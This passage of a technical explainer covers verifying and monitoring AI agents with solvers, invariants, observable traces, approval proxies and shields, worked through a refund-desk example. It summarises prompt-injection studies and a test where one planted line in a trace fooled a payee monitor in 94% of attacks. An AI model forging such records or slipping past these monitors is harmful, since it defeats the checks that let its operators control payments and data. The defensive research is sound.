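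Vendors are promoting the use of language models to write rules ahead of measurements of how well this works. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, in preview since early December, in which a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and tool-call logs. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that AWS's Marc Brooker concedes that Dogwood's rules can look hard to read and write, but says that the best coding agents already write them well. The article gives no figures to support this.

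### Test traces and recorded calls

The easiest way to check a specification is to write a few short traces and label each with the verdict people expect. The shop could write one in which C17 authenticates and the agent reads C18's order, and label it "must fail". The faulty rule would pass this trace, revealing the mistake. A trace with two refunds for the same order would expose the missing rule just as quickly. But somebody has to think of these traces, and a person who thinks of the double refund has already found the gap in the specification.

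Checking rules against recorded runs takes less imagination and is particularly good at exposing rules that block too much. Before a team accepts a rule change in Greenlight, it can see which recorded calls the change would block. If they include every guest customer's order, the rule is obviously too strict. However, the recordings don't include kinds of theft that no one has tried yet.

Even a short configuration file is worth testing. GitLab, which runs coding agents in a sandbox, calls its sandbox rules "simple to state and easy to get wrong". For instance, a user may not know whether the sandbox applies or ignores a project's own list of allowed sites. GitLab therefore suggests a test run that prints evidence of what the sandbox enforces. The run can also reveal that there is no sandbox. If a sandbox fails to start, the job continues without it and leaves only a warning in the log, unless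 an administrator has chosen otherwise.

Tests become weaker when the model writing the rules can see the tests. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may fit its policy to the existing tests and then fail badly on other inputs.

### Asking a solver

A solver can cover all inputs at once. Google's new verifier for its Common Expression Language, a notation for access rules, uses a solver called Z3. The German article *Google schickt Z3-Beweiser gegen KI-Sicherheitsregeln* gives the example of an engineer who assumes that every request uses either a low or a high port number:

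`port > 1024 or port <= 80`

A solver tests the assumption by searching for a port that makes the formula false. Any port from 81 to 1024 does, including 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. An engineer who had tried only ports 22, 80 and 8080 would not have noticed the problem.

NVIDIA applies the method to OpenShell, its sandbox software for agents, which checks an agent's outgoing requests against a policy. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents the method as a way to reason about changes to the permissions of long-running agents. The policy prover translates a sandbox's policy into constraints for Z3, which checks whether any concrete values satisfy a dangerous property. According to the guide *Policy Prover*, this is useful because people find it hard to keep track of how the parts of a policy interact. For example, a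 range of ports can make a list of allowed destinations far more permissive than it looks.

A query of this kind for the refund desk might involve two network rules. Rule A lets the agent read orders. A developer added rule B so that the agent could reach some test services, which use high port numbers:

`A: host = orders.shop.example and method = GET`

`B: host ends with .shop.example and port ≥ 8000`

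GET is the web's standard method for reading, while methods such as POST usually change something. The shop wants to be sure that the agent can't change the order database, so the dangerous property is:

`D: host = orders.shop.example and method ≠ GET`

The solver looks for values that make `(A or B) and D` true. Rule A can't contribute, since a method can't both be GET and not be GET. Rule B can, because the order database's address also ends in `.shop.example`. The solver might return this request:

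`host = orders.shop.example, port = 8443, method = POST`

Each rule looks harmless to someone who knows its purpose. If the developer narrows B to the host `test.shop.example`, both rules contradict D and the solver finds no solution. This result covers every combination of host, port and method, which no set of tests could.

A solver can also check a proposed change, much as Cedar's tool compares old rules with new ones. The new policy N stays within the shop's outer limit L if `N and not L` has no solution.

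NVIDIA also ran twelve sessions in which challenger agents tried to obtain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that contained write access, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. A second check behind a fallible reviewer is useful, though a malformed proposal is presumably easier to reject than a well-formed one for the same access.

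### Proving an invariant

The double refund involves more than one event, so the shop needs a statement about whole runs. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. A natural one for the refund desk is that the refunds for an order never add up to more than the customer paid. Let P be the price paid and R the total refunded so far, and let the monitor permit a refund of x only if:

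`R + x ≤ P`

R starts at 0, so R ≤ P holds before the first refund. The monitor permits a refund of x only if R + x ≤ P, and no other event changes R, so R ≤ P still holds after each event. It therefore holds throughout every run, whatever the model proposes, as long as the host processes refunds one at a time. For order 1182, a second refund would require 40 + 40 ≤ 40, which is false, so the monitor blocks it.

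In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove guarantees of this kind for the software around an agent. They assume the AI may produce any action of the permitted types, and prove that the containing layer enforces a stated boundary for every possible output. The proof assumes nothing about what the model has learned, so it should still hold if the model changes. The boundary must be expressible in terms of the events, arguments and state that the layer models. Sistla and colleagues also provide machine-checked proofs for their policy engine, Tether.

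### The invariant also has to be the right one

A solver or a proof compares one formal statement with another, and both statements can be wrong. The refund invariant counts only `refund` events. If the customer complains again and the agent uses `pay` to send $40 to an account the shop already has on record, R stays the same and the proof is still valid, even though the shop has lost $40.

Counting payments as well would fix this, but it would also make the monitor block a payment that the shop wanted to make. The $6 for return postage in the original conversation would bring the total to $46 on a $40 order. Somebody has to decide which payments count as refunds, and a solver can't make that decision.

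The network query has the same weakness, because D assumes that a GET request never changes anything. If the shop's cancellation link uses GET, the agent can cancel orders under rule A, and the solver will still correctly report that D has no solution.

Vendors don't always make this limit clear. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the launch of Greenlight that mathematical logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is fair if every relevant action passes through the check, but the claim about misinterpretation is wrong, because a language model drafts the rules from prose and can misinterpret it. Garman's colleague Bice was more careful, saying that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that an organisation has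 specified and modelled, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*.

Ordinary software has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision. A prover confirmed 49,280 conditions on the code, but the proofs missed several critical defects. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and regards each gap between one and the next as a serious difficulty for formal methods.

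Still, a second statement is worth adding, because a mistake in only one of the two will usually show up as a disagreement. It can also be easier to check. A shopkeeper can judge "Never refund more than the customer paid" more easily than the rules that enforce it. When the statements disagree, someone has to work out which is wrong. AutoCedar's model rewrites the policy until it agrees with the approved floors and ceilings, which is efficient if they are right, but if a floor is wrong, this process puts the mistake into the policy and certifies it.

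## What the trace must record

A monitor cannot apply even a correct rule if it lacks the facts the rule mentions. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of a banking assistant. In both, the agent calls `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`, in that order. In the harmless run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the supplier's account appears among the past transactions, and the money goes to that account. In the other run, an attacker's email tells the agent to make a payment. The past transactions are the same, but the money goes to an account whose number appears only in the text of the email.

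Suppose an agent makes two transfers, one to a supplier and one to a thief. If the monitor records only the names of the calls, the two traces are identical, so it must allow both transfers or block both, and it will be wrong about one of them. Recording the destination isn't enough, because an account number doesn't show whether it belongs to the supplier or the thief. The monitor also needs a record of where the agent got the number.

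### Histories that look the same

Control engineers stated the general condition in the 1980s, for devices that keep a machine or a factory within a specification by blocking some of its events. Schmidt, in *Supervision Under Partial Observation*, lists Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) among the main references, and Su, in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, sets out the definition. Let K be the set of histories that the specification allows, and let P(s) be the part of history s that the device can observe. K is observable if this holds for all histories s and s′ in K and every action a:

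`if P(s) = P(s′), K contains s followed by a, and a can happen after s′, then K contains s′ followed by a`

A rule is observable if two histories that look the same to the device never require different decisions on the same action. Suppose a bank's rule allows a payment to account X if the list of past transactions included X, and forbids it if X appeared only in an email. If the record omits where X appeared, the two histories look the same, so the rule is not observable.

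Su's theorem states that a device that permits exactly the histories in K exists if and only if K is observable, no event outside the device's control can break the specification, and K meets a technical condition about which histories count as complete. The second requirement resembles one that Basin and colleagues later proved for halting monitors. If engineers have a model of the system, a program can check observability in advance. According to Schmidt, the time this takes grows with the number of states in the model and with the square of the number of states in the specification. The refund desk has no such model, but its developers can still look for two conversations that would leave the same record but need different decisions.

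Which events the device observes can matter more than how many. In one of Su's examples, two vehicles travel along four sections of track and must never occupy the same one of the first three. Sensors report when a vehicle enters section 1 and when it enters section 4. With these reports, a controller with a single traffic light can hold one vehicle at the start until the other has reached section 4. If engineers move the second sensor to the entrance of section 3, the program that computes controllers finds no controller that works. The controller could not detect when a vehicle had left section 3, so it could never safely let the other one in.

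When a rule isn't observable, the shop can enforce a stricter one that is, but there may be no single best stricter rule. Suppose a customer may receive a voucher by email or on paper but not both, and the host can switch off the email tool but gets no record of what it sends. The shop can allow emails and forbid printing, or allow printing and switch off email. Both arrangements are safe, and neither is more permissive than the other. Allowing everything that either arrangement allows would be unsafe, because the host has no record of whether a voucher has already gone out by email. A shield that observes everything avoids this problem because it can permit every safe action.

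### Five general rules and three sets of recordings

Kekatos and colleagues tested how far existing recordings of agents support rules about history. They ran no agent. Instead, they converted recorded runs into events and passed them to MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. The recordings came from three public benchmarks:

- AgentDojo contains attacks in which someone plants instructions in the data an agent reads while it does banking, travel, office or Slack tasks.
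- STAC contains 483 attacks made of calls that look harmless individually, followed by a harmful last step.
- R-Judge contains 571 records, some safe and some unsafe.

They wrote five rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of action: destroying or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device or system. The first rule is:

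`always, for every action a: (destructive(a) → once approved(a))`

| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo row counts only attacks that succeeded. In 52.4% of them, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. The monitoring software did not cause the errors. On STAC, four monitors flagged the same number of attacks, and one of them uses an algorithm with a machine-checked proof.

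R-Judge's detection rate is low because most of its unsafe records involve bad advice, misinformation or leaked private information, where the harm lies in what the text means. About 29% of the STAC attacks are also of this kind.

The false positives are the bigger obstacle to using these rules. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a check that fires on 29.3% of harmless runs can select cases for people to review but shouldn't block actions. With only 123 harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. The rate also doesn't measure how many tasks would fail if the check blocked actions. In a live system, a blocked agent might ask for approval and then finish the task, or it might find a harmful way around the block, but recordings can't show either outcome.

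### Why the rules ignored history

The rules performed very differently across AgentDojo's subject areas. In banking, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel, where agents seldom move money or send data out, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. The rules were mostly reacting to what kind of action the agent took, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. If nothing is ever approved, then `once approved` is always false, and

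`always (risky → once approved)` becomes `always (not risky)`

The rules give the same verdicts as a list of forbidden verbs would. They count paying a bill as risky whether or not the bill is real, so they also flag most of the legitimate banking tasks.

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because the user had no opportunity to give any. Each run has exactly one user message, which states the task, and then the agent works alone. An approval has to respond to a proposal, so better logging could not have recovered any approvals. STAC has conversations, and Kekatos and colleagues found wording that grants permission in 39 of its 483 runs, but that wording came before the harmful step in only 3 of the 39.

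Kekatos and colleagues then searched τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. Of 1,980 recorded runs, 1,039 (52.5%) contained explicit permission from the user before such a change. In each of these, the user gave permission in reply to an agent message that contained no tool call. So approvals do occur when the set-up includes somebody who can give them. They could not measure detection on τ-bench because it contains no attacks, and they suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

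These τ-bench approvals would still be awkward for a monitor to use. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records approval, so the permission exists only as a sentence such as "yes, go ahead", and a program has to determine from the conversation what the customer agreed to. The permission must also come from the right person. At the refund desk, the payee rule requires an employee's approval, so a customer's "yes" cannot satisfy it.

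### Checking where the payee came from

The AgentDojo recordings do contain account numbers, and this allowed a more precise rule for the banking tasks:

`always, for every account p: (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))`

An account counts as known if it appeared earlier in a field for the sender or recipient of a transaction. The rule therefore accepts the supplier's account but not one mentioned only in the body of an email. It flagged 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2% under the general rule about money, and lowered the false-positive rate from 44.0% to 24.0%. A similar rule for office tasks allows emails only to addresses the agent has already seen in a directory, calendar or similar field. It reduced the detection rate from 42.5% to 39.2% and the false-positive rate from 15.2% to 10.9%.

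The banking improvement is real but probably smaller than 20 percentage points. That figure comes from only 25 harmless banking runs, in which false positives fell from 11 to 6. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 22 models separately and found a median reduction of 8 percentage points. The false-positive rate fell for 20 of the models and stayed the same for the other 2. It could not have risen, because the new rule flags a transfer only if the old one does.

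This rule also flags some harmless payments, because they go to a new account. To distinguish them from theft, a monitor needs an approval for that account, as the refund desk's payee rule requires, but the recordings contain no approvals.

A specific rule can also catch what general ones miss. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five general rules fired, because their keywords didn't cover granting access. A rule requiring consent before permanent access did fire, and it stopped firing when Kekatos and colleagues added a consent event to the record.

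### Turning calls into events

All these rules depend on translating raw tool calls into the events the rules mention. Kekatos and colleagues did this by keyword. For example, they counted a tool with "delete" in its name as destructive and one with "approve" as an approval.

The first list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". As a result, each of the 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` or `remove_user_from_slack` counted as an approval and turned off all five rules for the rest of the run. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Another error could cause false alarms because it counted `get_most_recent_transactions`, which only reads data, as a movement of money.

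Even after the corrections, the keywords put only 47 of 54 tools in the class a person had chosen. When the researchers used the person's choices instead, detection on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but false positives rose from 29.3% to 43.9%. The more accurate translation recognised more risky actions, and because the record contained no approvals, every newly recognised action triggered an alarm.

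Keywords would cause the same trouble at the refund desk, because "refund" matches the tool `get_refund_status`, which changes nothing, and misses `issue_store_credit`. A developer who knows the tools can write the translation by hand. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, call such a translation a connector and warn that any action or field it omits is a gap in the policy.

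Results are harder to translate than calls, because a tool often returns free-form text. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the others, somebody has to write and maintain a program that extracts values, such as an account number, from the output.

### A history that an attacker can write

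The payee rule has a weakness that the results so far don't reveal. The monitor computes `known_payee` from text in the trace, and some of that text comes from outsiders. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each successful attack that the rule had flagged, presenting the attacker's account as though it came from the bank's records. The rule then cleared 94% of the 403 banking attacks, and the email rule cleared 99% of 203 attacks in the same test. The added line misled only the monitor, because the agent's decisions had already been recorded.

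It might seem enough to accept account details only from tool results and ignore messages. But an email also reaches the agent as a tool result, and the email rule already had this restriction when 99% of the attacks passed. The repair is to bind each value to the lookup that returned it:

`known(p) = once (lookup(t) and next result(t, p))`

Here t identifies a lookup, and "next" is the event that follows it. An account is now known only if it was in the answer to a lookup that the agent actually made. With this definition, the added line cleared none of the attacks, and the rule flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before.

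Kekatos and colleagues point out that the repair does not stop an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers it. The repair also depends on which tools count as lookups. A call to `read_inbox` also returns an answer, so the bank has to accept payees from its account records and not from `read_inbox`.

They propose three further conditions but could not test them because the recordings lack the necessary fields. A trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must be explicitly confirmed.

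To find out how much each kind of information contributes, they repeated the banking analysis on traces with more and more detail:

| The trace records | Rule it supports | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged attacks cleared by a planted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the action | no transfers without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| also the recipient | transfers only to known payees | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
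| also the source of the value | the same, with payees bound to lookups | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| also approvals | transfers only to approved payees | no approvals in 1,545 runs | | |
| also time and state | time limits | no timestamps | | |

The second and third rows differ only in the last column. A company that tested both versions of the payee rule on ordinary recordings would find no difference and might keep the simpler one, which a single planted line can defeat.

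For the last row, the researchers wrote the logs themselves. One log tested a rule that allows data exports only within 24 hours of the customer's consent. MonPoly correctly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. This confirms that the monitor handles time correctly, but it doesn't show how often agents break such limits.

### Twelve fields, and what standard telemetry provides

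Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. They argue that this would take little effort, because the program that runs the tools has all the information at the time of the call. They name the fields but do not define each one, so the refund-desk examples in the table below follow one natural reading.

The table also compares the fields with those in OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to record what their software does. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool calls, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agent runs, and its *Gen AI* lists all the attributes.

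| Field | What it makes checkable at the refund desk | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | An identity check is valid for 15 minutes. | start and end of the span |
| `actor` | An employee approved the payee, not the customer or the agent. | agent's ID only |
| `tool` | The agent may not call the voucher tool. | tool's name |
| `action` | One rule covers every tool that pays out money. | no equivalent |
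| `object` | The order belongs to the authenticated customer. | only within the arguments |
| `recipient` | The refund goes to the original card. | only within the arguments |
| `source` | The card number came from the order's record. | a data source's ID, but not the origin of each value |
| `approval_id` | This payment has its own approval, and no other payment has used it. | no equivalent |
| `session_id` | The payee was on record before this conversation. | conversation's ID |
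| `state_before` | The order was not already refunded. | no equivalent |
| `state_after` | The refund changed the order's status. | no equivalent |
| `trust_domain` | An account number came from the shop's own systems, not from an outside email. | no equivalent |

The three benchmarks record tools and actions, and sometimes objects and recipients. None has real timestamps or records the state before and after a call. The list itself surprisingly omits the amount of money, which is needed to check the researchers' own condition that an approval must name the exact amount, or a rule that refunds may not exceed the price of the order. A shop would have to add an amount field or keep the full arguments of each call.

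OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out much more. OpenTelemetry recommends recording a tool's name, but a company must opt in to record the tool's arguments and results, as well as prompts and replies. This is sensible, because the data can be large and often contains private information. But under these defaults, each of the two bank transfers produces one span for each of `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. By Lin and Wonham's criterion, no device that reads only these spans can enforce the payee rule exactly, however good its specification language.

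Turning on the optional content would distinguish the two transfers, but a program would still have to extract the account numbers, and the trace would still not record approvals. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* makes the same criticism from the standpoint of an auditor, who would find no attribute for a person's approval and no link between an approval and the action it allowed.

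Two other features of telemetry make it a poor input for an enforcing monitor. Companies often store only a sample of their spans, so a monitor may miss an approval and raise a false alarm. A completed span also arrives after the operation has ended, too late to block it. The shop should therefore check calls in the host, where the arguments are available anyway, and can keep the sensitive parts out of its long-term logs. For production systems, OpenTelemetry similarly suggests storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and recording only a reference to it.

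These gaps may close. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 to revise and version them independently of its other conventions, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. The table uses the attributes from before the move.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An `approval_id` that the model supplies is no better as evidence than an `authenticated: true` that it writes into a refund call. Millstone and colleagues, at the software company Redpanda Data, propose a design in which the agent can't write anything that determines what it may do. (Some of the same authors had demonstrated a separate channel for such metadata on one agent, in a workshop paper earlier in 2026.) Every call and response between the agent and its tools passes through a proxy. The platform,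 not the agent, tells the proxy which agent is calling. Different agents have different restrictions, so an agent that could choose its own identity could escape the ones meant for it.

In this design, an approval applies to one complete request. Suppose the refund desk's agent proposes a $6 payment to account 9052. The proxy stores the request and sends nothing to the payment system until an employee approves it through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. If no decision arrives by the deadline, the proxy denies the request. If the agent later asks to pay $60, or to pay account 9025, it needs a new approval. Redpanda's production system also records who gave each approval and which version of the policy applied.

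Rules about earlier events need a history that the agent can't alter, with the events in a definite order. Millstone and colleagues also require the proxy to make related decisions one at a time, which prevents Dogwood's problem with simultaneous payments.

The researchers tested a simplified version on 71 tasks in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and support requests. They used four models, and all the agents in the main comparison had written instructions about handling data. A run failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if the agent made a forbidden change. The failure rate was 57.6% without the proxy and 0.2% with it. When the researchers weighted each scenario equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points. The share of runs in which the agent completed the whole task fell from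 79.1% to 60.9% with the proxy, partly because some tasks required things that the policy forbids.

This is good evidence for putting the check outside the model, but the tested version had no rules that depend on history, so the experiment provides no evidence about them. That version could also hold a request for approval but could not resume it afterwards. Redpanda's production system supports history-dependent rules and can resume held requests, but the experiment did not cover it.

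The proxy also doesn't track where each value came from, so it wouldn't distinguish the supplier's account from the attacker's on its own. Millstone and colleagues point to other systems for this, such as CaMeL, which attaches permissions to values and keeps them attached as the agent uses those values. Even with such tracking, a value may have no recorded source. In four of the 1,065 runs with the full proxy, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agent had inferred it from the person's name and the company's usual address format. A payee rule that requires a recorded lookup would correctly treat a guessed account number as unknown, while a rule that only forbids values from untrusted sources would let it through.

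## When the state or the effect of an action is hidden

Better logging does not help when a rule depends on a fact that nobody at the shop knows. Suppose the refund desk's agent calls `refund` for order 1182 and the connection to the bank times out. The log correctly records the call, its arguments and the missing reply, but it cannot record whether the bank received the request, because the shop has no way of knowing.

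### Keeping every possible state in view

After the time-out, the refund may be in one of three states:

- lost: the request never reached the bank;
- queued: the bank has the request and will pay overnight;
- done: the bank has paid.

Under the shop's rules, a customer may not get two refunds for one order, and the agent may not close a case unless the refund is done or on its way. Calling `refund` again is therefore safe only if the first request was lost, and `close` is safe only if it wasn't. In all three states, the agent can safely call `check`, which lists completed refunds, or `wait`, which leaves the case until the next morning.

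A shield can handle this by tracking the set of states that it cannot rule out, called the belief support. After an action a and an observation z, it replaces the old set B with a new one:

`B′ = all states s′ in which z is possible and which a can reach from some s in B`

It then permits an action only if the action is safe in every state in the set:

| Event | States not ruled out | Permitted actions |
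|---|---|---|
| `refund` times out | lost, queued, done | `check`, `wait` |
| `check` finds no refund | lost, queued | `check`, `wait` |
| `wait` until morning | lost, done | `check`, `wait` |
| `check` finds no refund | lost | `refund`, `check`, `wait` |

If the last check had found a refund, only "done" would have remained, and the agent could have closed the case.

Both checks gave the same answer, but another refund is safe only after the second, because by then the bank would have paid a queued request. A device that uses only the latest observation can't tell these situations apart. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) gives a similar example. (A POMDP is a model of an environment whose state the agent can't observe directly.) In a small maze, three cells look alike, but the agent has to go north from two of them and south from the third,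 so it must remember where it has been.

The shield still has to look ahead when the state is hidden. Suppose the shop had no `check` tool and a deadline ruled out waiting. Each of the three states would permit either `refund` or `close`, but neither would be safe in all three, so the agent would be stuck. To prevent this, the shield would have to block the first `refund` call whenever the connection might time out. A program that computes such a shield treats each set of states as a single state of a larger game and looks for the sets from which the agent can always stay safe.

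Junges and colleagues use a specification that requires a violation to have probability zero, so a one-in-a-million state in the set counts as much as a likely one. The shop therefore doesn't need to estimate how often requests get lost, but the shield will block actions because of states that almost never occur.

The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Three states form 7 non-empty sets, and the water tank's 602 states form about 10¹⁸¹, although most of those could never arise. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all by storing only the largest safe sets, since a strategy that is safe for a set is also safe for all its subsets. Their program uses a solver to find simple safe strategies first and then builds on them. It may miss some safe sets, and then the shield blocks more than it has to, but it can handle models with billions of sets.

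### What the model must contain

The refund shield relies on the bank clearing its queue every night. The bank doesn't do this on holidays, so a queued request is still in the queue the next morning, after the shield has dropped "queued" from its set. When `check` finds no refund, the shield treats the request as lost and permits a second one. The customer then receives $80 for a $40 kettle.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, state that how accurate a model must be depends on the specification. If the specification only forbids certain states, the model must contain every real transition but may contain others. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because a transition that doesn't exist can make the goal seem reachable from a state where it isn't. In both cases,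 the model must also be right about which observations each state can produce.

Adding the missing transition at the refund desk makes the shield safe but nearly useless. If a request may stay queued for any number of nights, a check that finds no refund never rules out "queued". As long as `check` finds nothing, the shield blocks both `refund` and `close`, and a customer whose request was lost never gets the money. The shop could improve the shield with a more precise assumption, such as a three-night limit on queuing, or a better observation, such as a tool that also lists queued refunds.

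Carr and colleagues tested shields of this kind on learning agents in six simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. It can see only nearby cells, but it can spend a turn scanning the whole grid. In another, it crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six worlds, with at most one per episode and 5,000 episodes of training:

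| Set-up | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the set of possible states without a shield helped it learn but did not make it safe. The shield usually sped up learning too. In the maze, an agent that moved at random hit a trap after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. Gradually phasing out the shield suits cases where an occasional failure is tolerable and the shield is too restrictive to keep.

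In the world with the faster robot, however, the shield barely improved the agent's rewards. Most of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway. The shield also doesn't steer the agent towards the exit. An agent moving at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it. At one point in a recorded run, the shield blocked two directions where the robot might have been, and the agent scanned the grid instead. The scan reduced the number of possible states, as `check` did at the refund desk.

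Computing a shield over sets of states soon takes a lot of computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and computes a small shield for each. Together the parts must cover every state, and each must include all the starting states in its area. Each part also includes the cells just across its border, so that its shield blocks steps into a trap there. While the agent runs, each shield tracks the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields permit.

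For a maze with 257 states, this reduced the computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a maze with 401 states, the divided method took 1,605 seconds, while the undivided one had not finished after 100,000. The paper claims that the method handles environments 100 times larger than before, but its published sizes support a smaller factor. The largest environment with a stated full size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest the undivided method managed.

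Dividing the environment makes the shields more cautious, because a small shield has to allow for the agent entering its part in more ways than it really can. That is probably one reason why only 75% of runs succeeded during training with the small shields, compared with 90% with a single shield. After training, both reached 95%, and the unshielded agent reached 40%. Neither kind of shield permitted any violations. (The counts for unshielded agents are identical to those from 2022, so they are probably not a new measurement.)

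The observation itself may also be wrong. If a vision system could mistake any position for any other, the shield could never rule out any position. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single reading with a set of states chosen to include the true one with high probability. The shield then applies one safety threshold to every action, which gives an overall guarantee but can leave the agent with no permitted action. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tested several designs on a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Shields that used the history of observations had a much better trade-off between failing and getting stuck than one that used only the latest observation.

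### Commands that hide their effects

In the refund example, the effect of `refund` was clear but the state was hidden. With a coding agent, the reverse is often true, because the agent acts through a shell (a text interface for running programs) and the text of a command may reveal little about what the programs will do.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What this deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile, and it could be only the build files or the source code and its whole history. A checker that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

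To measure the problem, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which running a requested tool would destroy a protected file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. A language model then approved or blocked the agent's commands on the basis of different information:

| The model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
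| also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| also a report of the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Given a prediction, the model blocked more of the dangerous commands, but it was too uncertain to approve the harmless ones. For the last row, the researchers ran each command in a sandbox and recorded what it did. They kept the changes if the model approved and otherwise restored the sandbox to its earlier state. This added about half a second per permitted command.

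### Tether, step by step

Tether, the system by Sistla and colleagues, also observes what a command does before deciding, but it applies fixed rules instead of asking a model. Their example is a company whose server inventory must not leave its computers. The agent may read the inventory for local checks, and it may upload a status report to GitHub, a site for sharing code. It proposes three commands:

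1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory over the report.
3. Upload the report.

The first and third commands are identical, but Tether has to permit the first and block the third. It handles each command as follows.

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system. The command reads the real files, but its changes go into the layer. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
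2. A tracing program records the command's system calls. These are the requests that every program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, writes to one or connects to another computer.
3. Tether translates the system calls into 11 abstract actions, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`. If a process reads one file and then overwrites another, Tether infers a copy. If it reads a file and then sends something over the network, Tether infers an upload of that file.
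4. It checks these actions against the rules, which refer to sensitivity labels on the files, and updates the labels after each permitted action.
5. If the rules permit everything, it commits the changes to the real file system. If not, it discards them. It forwards a held network request only if the rules permit everything the command has done so far.

The labels come from an older method called information-flow control. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, a system that uses it labels data, tracks the labels while programs work on the data, and enforces rules about them. Tether's specification has four levels of confidentiality, Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and separate labels for trusted and untrusted data. In the example, the inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public, and a simplified rule permits an upload only if the file is Public:

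| Command | Inferred action | Verdict | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | permitted | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(inventory, report)` | permitted | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | blocked | Sensitive |

The same rule works if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, because each copy keeps the label. The agent can still upload a different report that it copied from a public template. A cruder rule, such as "upload nothing written after the inventory was opened", would catch every chain of copies but also block the harmless report.

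Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, which is everything the model has read so far. Leaving aside the labels of folders, the main updates are:

`read(f): context := max(context, label(f))`

`write(f): label(f) := max(label(f), context)`

`copy(f, g): label(g) := label(f)`

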